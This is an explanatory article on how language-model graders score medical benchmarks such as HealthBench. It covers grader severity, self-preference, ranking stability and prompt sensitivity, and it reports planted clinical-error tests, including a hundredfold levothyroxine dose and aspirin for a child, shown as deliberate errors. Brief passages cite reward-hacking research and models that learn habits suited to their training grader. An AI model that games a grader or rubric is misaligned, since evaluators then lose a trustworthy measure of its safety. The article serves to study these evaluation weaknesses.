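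If the criteria are wrong, a grader can agree perfectly with physicians and still give a bad score. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found faults in the original. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gives 7 points for suggesting that the user might split or skip a dose of her antidepressant. Another deducts 10 points for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist. In a conversation about severe chest pain, a reply loses 8 points for explaining what to do when the ambulance crew arrives. If a physician and a grader agreed that the reply gave this explanation, the validation would count their agreement as a success, even though the score penalized good advice. Over a third of the problems the team corrected came from the original benchmark rather than from translation or differences between countries.

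Another weakness is that the physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 standard criteria used in HealthBench Consensus. The full HealthBench and HealthBench Hard rely mostly on criteria written for a single conversation, such as a warning about one patient's aspirin allergy. The data doesn't show whether these are easier to check because they are more specific, or harder because they need more medical knowledge.

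A grader's performance on one kind of criterion may not carry over to another. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma was more lenient on conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the standard ones. Hisada and colleagues also tested graders on 412 English HealthBench cases that overlapped with their own conversations. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the 0.728 that physicians scored against each other, although graders had looked better than physicians on the Japanese key. Differences in the language, the criteria or the way the team settled disagreements could each explain the reversal.

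The validation data also can't include replies from Astra or Sol, because the HealthBench verdicts date from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes. If their remaining mistakes are subtler, a grader that was good enough for the older replies may miss more of them.

### Whether grading errors cancel out

A laboratory could accept all of this and still defend its scores, because a benchmark reports an average over hundreds or thousands of conversations. That average can be accurate even if some verdicts are wrong, since the errors largely cancel when a grader is too generous on some replies and too strict on others.

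In the results from Japan, Qwen's score for a single conversation differed from the physicians' key by 14.4 points on average, which would make it unreliable for grading any one reply. If those errors were independent, however, its average score over 525 conversations would typically be off by only about 0.8 points, and over 5,000 conversations by about 0.25.

But Qwen's scores were also 4.6 points too low on average. Adding more conversations doesn't reduce this error, and it cancels out in a comparison between two models only if it affects both equally.

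On HealthBench Professional, Astra's gain over Sol is about 48 of the 1,135 criteria. If the grader got 20% of its verdicts wrong, like Grader A, it would make about 227 mistakes for each model. If those mistakes were random, they alone would typically make the two models' totals differ by about 21 criteria with one answer per question, and by as few as 7 or 8 when averaged over eight answers. Random mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, even with a grader this inaccurate.

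A systematic preference could produce the gain more easily. If the grader wrongly favoured Astra on 48 more criteria than Sol, about 4% of the total, the whole gain would be false. Li and colleagues list several known tendencies that could have this effect. Judges may prefer longer answers, overvalue fluent writing with weak reasoning, or favour models related to themselves. They can also share weaknesses with the models they judge. If Astra and its grader have both learned the same outdated advice about a drug, the grader will accept that advice whenever it appears.

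An overall macro F1 can't rule this out, because it pools replies from different models and doesn't show which model the mistakes favor. To check Astra's gain, physicians would have to mark a sample of answers from both Astra and Sol without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI could then report how far the grader's score was above or below the physicians' for each model. If that difference was about the same for both models, the gain would stand even if the grader often disagreed with physicians on individual verdicts.

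### The noise ceiling

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is nearing its noise ceiling, but it doesn't estimate where that ceiling is. Astra's length-adjusted score is only 58.3 out of 100, so it is unclear why a better model couldn't earn the remaining 42 or so points.

Grading errors could account for some of the missing points. Grader A wrongly rejected 10 of the 77 criteria (13%) that the physician marked as met. With that grader, a perfect reply would score about 87 rather than 100. This is still far above 58, so errors of this size can't explain a ceiling near Astra's score.

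Disagreement about what belongs in the rubric could matter more. Two physicians writing rubrics for the man with chest pain would both give points for telling him to call an ambulance. One might also give points for telling him not to drive, and the other for telling him to unlock his front door. A sensible, concise reply could earn most of the points on one list and far fewer on the other, and no model has information about which physician wrote the list. The 60,896 verdicts don't measure this disagreement, because they record whether a reply met a given criterion, not whether other physicians would have included that criterion.

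The results so far are consistent with scores nearing a ceiling on part of the test. From Sol to Astra, the raw score on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard rose by 3.1 points. The score on the other 4,000, calculated from the full score, rose by only about 0.9 points, from 61.7 to 62.6. Progress has therefore slowed most on the easier conversations, as expected near a ceiling, while scores on Hard still seem to have room to improve. The slow progress could also mean that OpenAI's recent training did little for ordinary health questions.

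HealthBench Consensus looks closer to its limit, with every model in the card scoring above 95. The last 4 or 5 points could be grading errors or real failures that every model shares. Physicians could find out by reading the replies that lost points. The test would have little left to measure if they considered most of those replies acceptable, but it would still be useful if they found real omissions, despite the nearly identical scores.

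OpenAI found that HealthBench Professional predicts gains on the company's other tests better than the older benchmark does. A noise ceiling on the older benchmark could explain this. So could a difference in subject matter, if those other tests resemble clinicians' work more than patients' questions.

A more direct test would have a second group of physicians write new rubrics for the same conversations without seeing the old ones. If Astra beat Sol on the old rubrics but not on the new ones, its lead would depend on the preferences of the physicians who wrote the old ones. Researchers could also ask a panel of physicians to improve Astra's replies until every panelist preferred the new versions, then have the usual grader score them. If the scores barely rose, HealthBench would no longer reward better answers.

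## What changes when a different model grades

Checking a grader against physicians takes a lot of their time. A quicker test is to have a different language model grade the same answers against the same criteria, then compare the results. If a conclusion changes, the difference must come from the grading, because the answers are the same.

Changing the grader can raise or lower every score, because graders differ in severity (how strict they are on average). It can also change the ranking of the models. A grader may also mark answers from its own model family more generously, which researchers call self-preference.

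Self-preference is easy to confuse with general leniency. The medical assistant *MDIA* scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It runs on Gemini models, so self-preference could explain the difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may grade other systems just as leniently. We can't tell which explanation is right from one system's scores.

### Grader severity

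OpenAI published HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran the same model at low reasoning effort and graded its answers with Gemma-4-31B. They then regraded the same answers with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Grader | Answers | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's, low effort | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's, high effort | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
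| Gemma-4-31B | New, low effort | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same new answers | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Compared with OpenAI's low-effort figures, Gemma's scores are 6.9 points higher on the full set, 11.6 higher on Hard and 6.4 lower on Consensus.

This comparison doesn't quite hold the answers fixed, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated new ones, and better answers could explain the higher scores. They reject that explanation because their low-effort answers outscored even OpenAI's high-effort ones on the full set and on Hard. Other results in the table support them. Better answers should have raised the Consensus score too, but it fell. Qwen also graded the same answers as Gemma and gave them 9.4 more points on the full set and 15.8 more on Hard, a difference only the grader can explain.

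Adding a constant to one grader's scores doesn't convert them into another's, because Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria and stricter on others. Adding 6.9 points to a GPT-4.1 score would underestimate Gemma's score on Hard and overestimate it on Consensus, where Gemma gives lower scores than GPT-4.1.

In the first two columns, though, the increases are roughly proportional to the points gpt-oss-120b missed with GPT-4.1 as the grader, which were 47.0 on the full set and 77.2 on Hard. Gemma's scores are higher by about 15% of the missing points on both sets, and Qwen's by about 35%. A grader that did this for every model would raise weak models more than strong ones and so shrink the gaps between them. A 4.2-point lead like Astra's would become 3.6 points at 15% and 2.7 at 35%. These are rough figures based on one model, but they show that a grader's severity doesn't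 always cancel out when one score is subtracted from another.

A grader's agreement with physicians doesn't show how strict it is either. In the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the physicians' verdicts almost as well as Qwen3.8-27B, but its scores were 13.0 points too low on average, compared with 4.6 for Qwen. All nine grader configurations were too strict, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the strictest, with scores 21.9 points too low.

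How strictly a model grades also depends on how the criteria are written. Dixit and Hosseini split up criteria that give full points for any one of several items. In the conversations that contained such criteria, this lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 8.4 points when it graded its own answers and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers.

### Ranking stability

In Flathers and colleagues' mental-health study, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded the same stored answers from all 20 models. The average score across all models and graders was 52.4. Gemini's grades averaged 7.7 points above that, GPT-4.1's 3.2 below and Haiku's 4.5 below. A model's score could therefore differ by about 12 points depending on the grader.

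The rankings were almost identical, however. The team compared them using Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models two graders put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Twenty models form 190 pairs. GPT-4.1 and Haiku put 184 in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, so their tau is (184 − 6) ÷ 190 = 0.937. Tau is 0.926 for Haiku and Gemini, and 0.947 for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

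Most of the 190 pairs were easy to order, so these high figures are weak evidence of how the graders compare on close pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo finished far behind every other model, and all three graders ordered its 19 pairs the same way. Only 31 pairs had models within 2 points of each other on the three graders' average. All six disagreements between GPT-4.1 and Haiku were among those 31, so the order of nearly one in five close pairs depended on which of the two graded them.

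The size of a gap also varied with the grader:

| Lead | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Fable 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large over Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Mistral Large's 2.1-point lead turned into a small deficit when Haiku graded the same answers. Opus 5 stayed ahead of Fable 5 with every grader, but its lead varied by 2.9 points. If Astra's 4.1-point raw lead over Sol on HealthBench Professional shrank by that much, Astra would still be ahead by 1.2 points, but its 1.3-point gain on the full HealthBench would disappear. Opus 5 and Fable 5 both come from Anthropic, so comparing models from the same laboratory, such as GPT-5.5 and Sol, does not guarantee a stable gap.

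Conclusions can depend even more on the grader when it picks the better of two whole answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained existing models further on medical text, then used this method to compare them with the originals on 516 patient cases. Their version of EuroLLM-9B, a small open model, won 34.2% of the comparisons with Qwen3.8-27B as the grader, 50.5% with Gemma-4-31B and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B (ties count as half a win). So the medical training appeared to make the model worse, make no difference or improve it, depending on the grader. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest figures are nearly 30 points apart, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The trained version of the much larger Apertus-70B won between 84.5% and 90.1% of its comparisons with all three graders.

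Some results barely change with a different grader. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 gave better answers when its prompt included a list of relevant quality criteria. GPT-4.1 and o3 graded the same saved answers. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 3.8 with o3, and awareness of context rose by 27.2 and 26.7. The gains on the other three qualities also differed by about a point or less between graders. But OpenAI made GPT-5 and both graders, so this check couldn't reveal a preference that its models share.

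Averages can also stay stable when graders disagree a lot about individual answers. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three graders from different model families scored pairs of HealthBench answers in which one answer contained an inserted error. All three agreed on whether the original won, tied or lost in only about 38% of pairs. Many of the disagreements may have been minor, since a single changed verdict can turn a tie into a win.

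### Self-preference

To find out whether a grader favours its own answers, one first has to remove its general severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a grader and one of the 20 models in the mental-health study, and the three graders gave its answers very different scores:

| Grader | Score for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | Severity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8 | +7.7 | 46.1 |
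| GPT-4.1 | 41.9 | −3.2 | 45.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.3 | −4.5 | 45.8 |

Gemini scored its own answers 12.2 points above the average of the other two graders, but most of that gap came from its leniency towards all the models, not favouritism towards itself. After adjusting for each grader's severity, Gemini's score for its own answers was only about 0.6 points above the others' average.

The same correction also removed an apparent bias of some models against their own answers. Before it, Haiku scored its own answers 5.9 points lower than the other graders did, and GPT-4.1 scored its own 4.4 points lower. After it, Flathers and colleagues found self-preference of +0.9 points for Haiku, +0.6 for Gemini and +0.4 for GPT-4.1, and all three 95% intervals included zero.

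Those figures show how each grader treats its own answers, but laboratories usually have one of their models grade another. The published scores also allow a rough check for favouritism in that case. After correction for each grader's severity, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 1.5 points more than the other two graders did. It was just as generous to Claude Opus 5 (1.5 points) and more generous to Grok 4.5 (1.9), so the scores show no sign that it favoured OpenAI's newer model.

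The correction assumes that a grader is equally strict with every model, and it works only if the test includes enough models from other families. All five models in the Astra card's health table come from OpenAI. If an OpenAI grader favoured all five equally, we couldn't distinguish that preference from general leniency. Comparing graders also can't reveal a bias they all share, such as one towards confident writing.

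Self-preference is a greater concern when OpenAI compares its models with Anthropic's than when it compares two of its own. In the launch post, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Astra led Claude Fable 5 by 2.5 points. The study didn't test GPT-5.4, but its interval for GPT-4.1 includes a self-preference of up to 1.4 points, more than half of that lead.

Self-preference can also make a new model look worse. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade Opus 5 and compared the result with Opus 4.8's own score. If Opus 4.8 also graded its own answers, and favours them, the reported improvement is too small.

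Training can give a model habits that suit a particular family of graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared the HealthBench scores of models trained with different graders, using first GPT-4o-mini and then GLM-5.3-Flash to mark the answers. The model trained with GPT-4o as its grader scored 5.1 points lower when GLM-5.3-Flash marked it, while the one trained with DeepSeek-v3.1 scored only 0.7 lower. The GPT-4o-trained model led one trained with a Qwen grader by 2.6 points under GPT-4o-mini but trailed it by 0.5 under GLM-5.3-Flash.

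A laboratory that grades with its own model should therefore have an outside model regrade at least the closest comparisons. Before choosing a grader, Hisada and colleagues decided that if it shared a developer with one of the tested models, they would also report that model's rank under a second grader.

Regrading is cheap compared with releasing a frontier model. In the Japanese study, one verdict cost $0.00084 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.00586 with Claude Opus 5.5. Grading eight answers to every conversation in HealthBench Professional takes about 9,080 verdicts per model, which would cost roughly $8 to $53 at those prices. Longer conversations would cost more to grade, but the expense hardly explains why the Astra card has no second grader.

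### The grader's prompt, temperature and version

A grader is a model plus its settings, including its prompt, and changing the settings can change the score. HealthBench's standard grading prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reproduce in full, has rules that affect verdicts. If a criterion lists side effects after the words "such as", a reply doesn't have to mention all of them. If a criterion describes a mistake, the grader should mark it as met only when the reply makes that mistake. Without the second rule, a grader might mark "Is overly verbose" as met because a reply was concise, and the reply would lose points.

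Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Japanese study, Qwen3.8-27B's scores were 4.6 points too low with reasoning turned off, 10.9 at low effort and 8.0 at medium effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores were 19.2 points too low both with and without reasoning, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each grader.

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The default for HealthBench grading is 0.5, but Flathers and colleagues used 0 to make the verdicts repeatable. Hisada and colleagues ran their main grader at 0.7 and found that 7.3% of verdicts changed when it regraded the same answers against the same criteria. At that rate, about 83 of the 1,135 verdicts on HealthBench Professional would change. If the changes were equally likely in either direction, they would typically move the score by about 0.8 points with one answer per conversation,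 or 0.3 with eight. A temperature of 0 should remove most of this noise, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate, because a grader that misapplies a criterion will probably do so the same way every time.

The grader's version matters because companies can update a model without changing its name. Flathers and colleagues therefore specify the GPT-4.1 release of April 14, 2025. When a laboratory switches to a new grader, it has to regrade its old answers to keep the scores comparable.

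A correction for how strictly a model grades may be wrong if it was measured with a different prompt. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, rewording the instructions changed which graders were strictest. The rank correlation (tau) between the two severity orders was only 0.56.

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from safety testing. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge whether six models' replies to 400 requests were harmful. It marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and style of instruction, rewording changed the figure by up to 20.1 percentage points. For example, one prompt called the grader a "senior AI safety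 evaluator" and another called it a "seasoned content safety specialist".

The rankings were again fairly stable, with an average tau of 0.89, and the models that changed places were mostly close together. DeepSeek V3 stayed last for safety with almost every prompt, while the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often depended on the wording.

Those large swings probably overstate the problem for HealthBench. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the share of replies marked as harmful moved by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. Whether a reply tells someone to call an ambulance is usually less open to interpretation than whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text is harmful. In HealthBench, the prompt's wording is more likely to matter for criteria about whether a reply was suitably cautious or gave enough detail.

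## Testing whether graders notice clinical errors

Comparing a grader with physicians or other graders shows how well it judges the listed criteria, but can't reveal a mistake that no criterion mentions. If the rubric in the chest-pain example had no line about aspirin, the comparison would miss the mistaken aspirin advice.

Planted-error tests measure how often such mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers take an answer, insert one known clinical mistake, change nothing else and have the grader score both versions against the same criteria. If the score doesn't fall, the benchmark has failed to detect the mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford did this thousands of times on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

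### A hundredfold dose error

Farrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers that get indistinguishable scores even though one contains a hundredfold dose error. The example below is invented, but it uses HealthBench's scoring method.

A 60-year-old woman newly diagnosed with an underactive thyroid asks how to start taking levothyroxine, a hormone tablet. One answer tells her to take 50 micrograms a day. A second answer is identical except that it says 5 milligrams, 100 times as much.

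| Criterion | Points | 50 micrograms | 5 milligrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take it on an empty stomach | +5 | Met | Met |
| Says to keep it apart from calcium and iron tablets | +4 | Met | Met |
| Says she will need a follow-up blood test | +6 | Met | Met |
| Says to get help for chest pain or palpitations | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests stopping the tablets once she feels better | −8 | Not met | Not met |
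| Score | | 15/20 (75%) | 15/20 (75%) |

All ten verdicts are correct, so they would agree perfectly with physicians' verdicts, even though a woman who followed the second answer could end up in hospital.

A criterion that took away 10 points for an excessive starting dose would lower the second answer to 5/20, or 25%. But the physician who wrote the rubric would have had to anticipate that mistake, along with a wrong target for the blood test, a missed drug interaction and many others. A general criterion such as "is medically accurate" covers all of them but gives the grader no dose to compare with the answer, so the result depends on what the grader knows about levothyroxine.

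### Specific and general criteria

To measure how much specific criteria help, Farrow and colleagues first used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a plausible false one. The questions come from the titles of research papers and the correct answers from their conclusions. A language model wrote the false answers, and MedHallu rates each as easy, medium or hard to detect, depending on how many of three strong models it fooled. Farrow and colleagues dropped 510 of their initial 1,000 pairs because the correct answer referred to its own study, with phrases such as "our findings". The false answers rarely did this, which would have given the correct ones an unfair advantage.

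Three graders scored the remaining 490 pairs against three kinds of rubric. The general rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, such as being free of factual errors. A model called OpenRubrics wrote about eight broad criteria per question. RubricHub, a more elaborate system, wrote about 29 per question and included particular facts in them.

The measure is called paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of ties

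A paired AUROC of 1 means the correct answer always scored higher, and 0.5 is the result expected from chance. With the general rubric, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 51.3% of the hard pairs and gave both answers the same score in 25.6%. Ties count as half, so its paired AUROC was 0.513 + 0.128 = 0.641.

| Grader, hard pairs only | General rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
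| Qwen3-14B | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.792 |

With the general rubric, Qwen, the smallest grader, did worse than chance on hard pairs, preferring the false answer in 46.7% of them and the correct one in 26.2%. RubricHub's criteria raised it almost to GPT-4.1's level, because they gave it missing facts to check the answer against. GPT-4.1 had less to gain from these criteria, and it did slightly better with the general rubric on the easy and medium pairs, although the differences were small enough to be chance.

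Farrow and colleagues then removed the criteria that a grader could check by looking something up, which made up 79% of RubricHub's criteria for the hard questions. GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on those questions fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria, which covered matters such as tone and structure, often gave both answers the same score.

Even 0.792 probably overstates how well specific criteria work in practice. RubricHub wrote its criteria with access to the rest of the paper's abstract, which often contained the evidence for the correct answer. A much simpler program that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did about as well. A physician writing a HealthBench rubric has no document listing the facts that a future model might get wrong.

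### Planting errors in benchmark answers

For the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Farrow and colleagues drew up 13 types of clinical error from published studies of medical chatbots and revised the list with clinicians. They then used two models to identify which types could be added to each answer, since a dosage error, for example, needs a dose to change. If both models identified a type as possible, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite edited the answer to add that error, without access to the rubric.

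For dosage errors, the team instructed the model to choose the riskiest change and make it wherever the same value appeared, so that the answer didn't contradict itself. A program checked that the edit was small, which for a dose meant replacing at most six tokens (words or parts of words). Another model checked that the error was of the intended type, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. If an edit failed, the team allowed one more attempt before discarding it.

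To find out whether the errors mattered, two reviewers assessed each of 117 of the HealthBench pairs. The 12 reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One answer about a child's ear infection recommended aspirin for the pain instead of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children.

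The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of pairs. They differed most over errors that made an answer sound better supported without changing the advice, such as an invented study attached to a correct statistic. The reviewers saw each change highlighted beside the original text, which may have made them more likely to consider it important.

### How often the score fell

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in the score.

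| Benchmark | Pairs | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The share of scores that fell overstates how many errors the grader caught, because graders are inconsistent and some scores fall or rise for reasons unrelated to the error. When GPT-4.1 regraded all the HealthBench pairs at temperature 0, the result changed for 13% of them, for example from a fall to a tie. If inconsistency raises scores as often as it lowers them, we can estimate how often the error itself lowered the score by subtracting the share of rises from the share of falls. This gives about 20% of pairs on HealthBench (31.1% − 11.2%) and about 3% on Professional. These estimates are rough because the error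 may have caused some of the rises. An invented study, for example, could earn points on a criterion for providing evidence.

HealthBench Professional did worst, although OpenAI recommends it for measuring further progress and Astra gained most on it. Its rubrics have only about two criteria per conversation, so they leave most of an answer unchecked. Suppose a model made a serious error in one answer out of ten, and 7% of those errors lowered the answer's score by 50 points each. The model's overall score would drop by 0.10 × 0.07 × 50 = 0.35 points, far less than Astra's 4.2-point gain over Sol. Astra could therefore have made that gain while making more serious errors than Sol, fewer, or about the same number.

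That calculation needs an assumed penalty because paired AUROC treats a 1-point drop in score the same as a 50-point drop. *RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for evaluating personal health assistants, tracks how often damaged input lowers the score and by how much on average. A laboratory reporting a planted-error test would need to give both figures.

### Which errors went unnoticed

The next table leaves out failure to ask for necessary information, which appeared in only six HealthBench pairs. The missing-criteria column gives the share of altered HealthBench answers for which a panel of three language models found no conversation-specific criterion relevant to the error. The changed-care column gives the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer judged that the error could change diagnosis or management.

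| Error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Score fell, HealthBench | Score fell, Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 45% | 60.5% | 14.2% |
| Missed contraindication: a drug unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care needlessly | 72% | 47% | 46.6% | 7.3% |
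| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 35% | 33.6% | 9.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31.3% | 12.1% |
| Overgeneralisation from limited evidence | 67% | 64% | 20.3% | 5.9% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 19.9% | 3.6% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19.0% | 5.5% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 88% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

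Every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error thought it could change the patient's care, but reviewers saw only nine pairs of each type, so this rate is imprecise. These errors rarely lowered the score. Dosage errors raised the HealthBench score in 11.6% of pairs, and the paired AUROC was 0.541, with a 95% interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

The benchmark was much better at detecting under-triage. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer should mention emergency care, and any answer that tells the patient to wait will fail that criterion. It is much harder to predict which threshold an answer will get wrong, since the answer might contain a dozen numbers.

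Added falsehoods are also hard to catch because most of the criteria check for what an answer should include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified about 76% of HealthBench's rubric as checking for something that should be present and 22.5% for something that should be absent. An answer can contain an invented study or a baseless diagnosis and still include everything the physician wanted.

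Longer rubrics alone don't solve this. HealthBench conversations with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria often changed scores in the wrong direction. Paired AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics, 0.638 for medium-length ones and 0.597 for the longest. Only about 8% of the conversation-specific criteria that the panel checked concerned the planted error. Even a relevant criterion can miss the error, because it may require an answer to mention a drug but not to give the correct dose.

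### Other graders and other answers

Farrow and colleagues also had three graders score the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, this time with errors inserted by DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Grader | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

GLM had a lower share of ties than the other graders, but it also preferred the altered answer nearly twice as often, so it was not the best grader. Gemini's improvement over GPT-4.1 was more convincing. Its paired AUROC was 0.851 for under-triage, compared with 0.686, and 0.780 for unsupported diagnoses, compared with 0.512. But all three graders scored between 0.537 and 0.549 for threshold errors. A more knowledgeable grader can use a general criterion to catch more errors, but it still marks only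 what the rubric covers.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answer. Paired AUROC was 0.608 for answers from o3, 0.621 for Kimi K3, a 2026 model, and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. Errors were harder to detect in longer answers, and o3 wrote the longest, but length explained less than half of the differences between models. If this pattern holds for newer models, mistakes by the best ones may be the least likely to affect their scores. Three models are too few to establish that, and Kimi K3's result is close to o3's.

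### Reversed sentences, filler and missing information

HealthBench scores do fall sharply when answers are damaged more heavily. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) reversed the meaning of a growing share of the sentences in answers, and scores fell with a slope of about −0.38. If the slope is the change in score, on a 0 to 1 scale, as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing a tenth of the sentences would lower the score by about 4 points out of 100.

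This is compatible with the Oxford results. A typical o3 answer had the equivalent of about 20 sentences, so by the same slope, reversing one of them would lower the score by about 2 points on average. That average could easily come from many answers whose scores don't change and a few whose scores fall a lot. A test that reverses many sentences therefore shows that a benchmark can detect a thoroughly bad answer, but shows little about whether it can detect one dangerous line in a good answer.

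Sharma and colleagues found that graders responded much less to irrelevant text. They often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences this way before the score dropped by a quarter. OpenAI's length correction partly compensates for this, because it deducts 2.9 points for 1,000 characters of filler on HealthBench Professional.

Graders can also miss a change in the criterion when the answer stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. For example, an answer that met "tells him to call an ambulance" should fail "does not tell him to call an ambulance". The grader reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a LLaMA model. It seems to have judged whether the answer looked good more than whether it met the criterion. The rate probably varies a great deal between graders,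 so GPT-5.4 may not do as badly, but the test would be easy to repeat.

Graders also have trouble detecting missing information. Farrow and colleagues cite studies by DeLucia and colleagues and by Watanabe and colleagues as evidence that language-model judges fail to identify incomplete answers and cases that the available information can't settle. In Farrow and colleagues' own tests, deleting a critical step lowered the HealthBench score in only a third of pairs, even though 65% of the altered answers had a relevant criterion. When prompted directly, GPT-4.1 marked about 45% of o3's unaltered answers as failing to seek necessary information. Some of those answers may have needed a follow-up question, but a criterion met that often is little use for finding the planted cases.

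### Remedies and their false alarms

The simplest remedy is to add the 13 error types to every rubric as negative criteria. Farrow and colleagues tried this on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The grader detected 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors, but only 30.8% of dosage errors, 16.7% of threshold errors and 2.2% of omissions. Fewer than 2% of the original answers met each negative criterion, except the one about seeking information, so false alarms appeared to be rare.

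The result for invented evidence was misleading. The team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still marked 29 of them as fabricated. In one case, its explanation was that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies published before 2024. The false-alarm rate had looked low because it was measured on o3's original answers, not answers with real citations. This criterion would penalise a model that searched the web and cited new research correctly.

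Another option is to check facts against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues adapted a method from Google DeepMind in which a model splits an answer into claims, runs a web search for each and decides whether the results support it. They applied it to 380 HealthBench pairs in which the planted error had not changed the score. The method picked out the error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught 77.6% of the errors overall and 83% of the dosage errors.

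But the method also flagged the corresponding passage in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. The instructions probably caused many of the others, since they required the model to reject any claim that the search results didn't address, even one it judged to be true. The average answer contained about 32 claims. If the method flagged the other claims at the same rate, a clinician would have to read around 17 flagged claims per answer to find the one that mattered.

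Better sources might reduce the false alarms. The team considered MedScore, which checks claims against a collection of medical texts, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and would have exceeded their budget. They spent $1,136 on all model use in the benchmark experiments, including answers, edits and grading, which is a small amount by a laboratory's standards.

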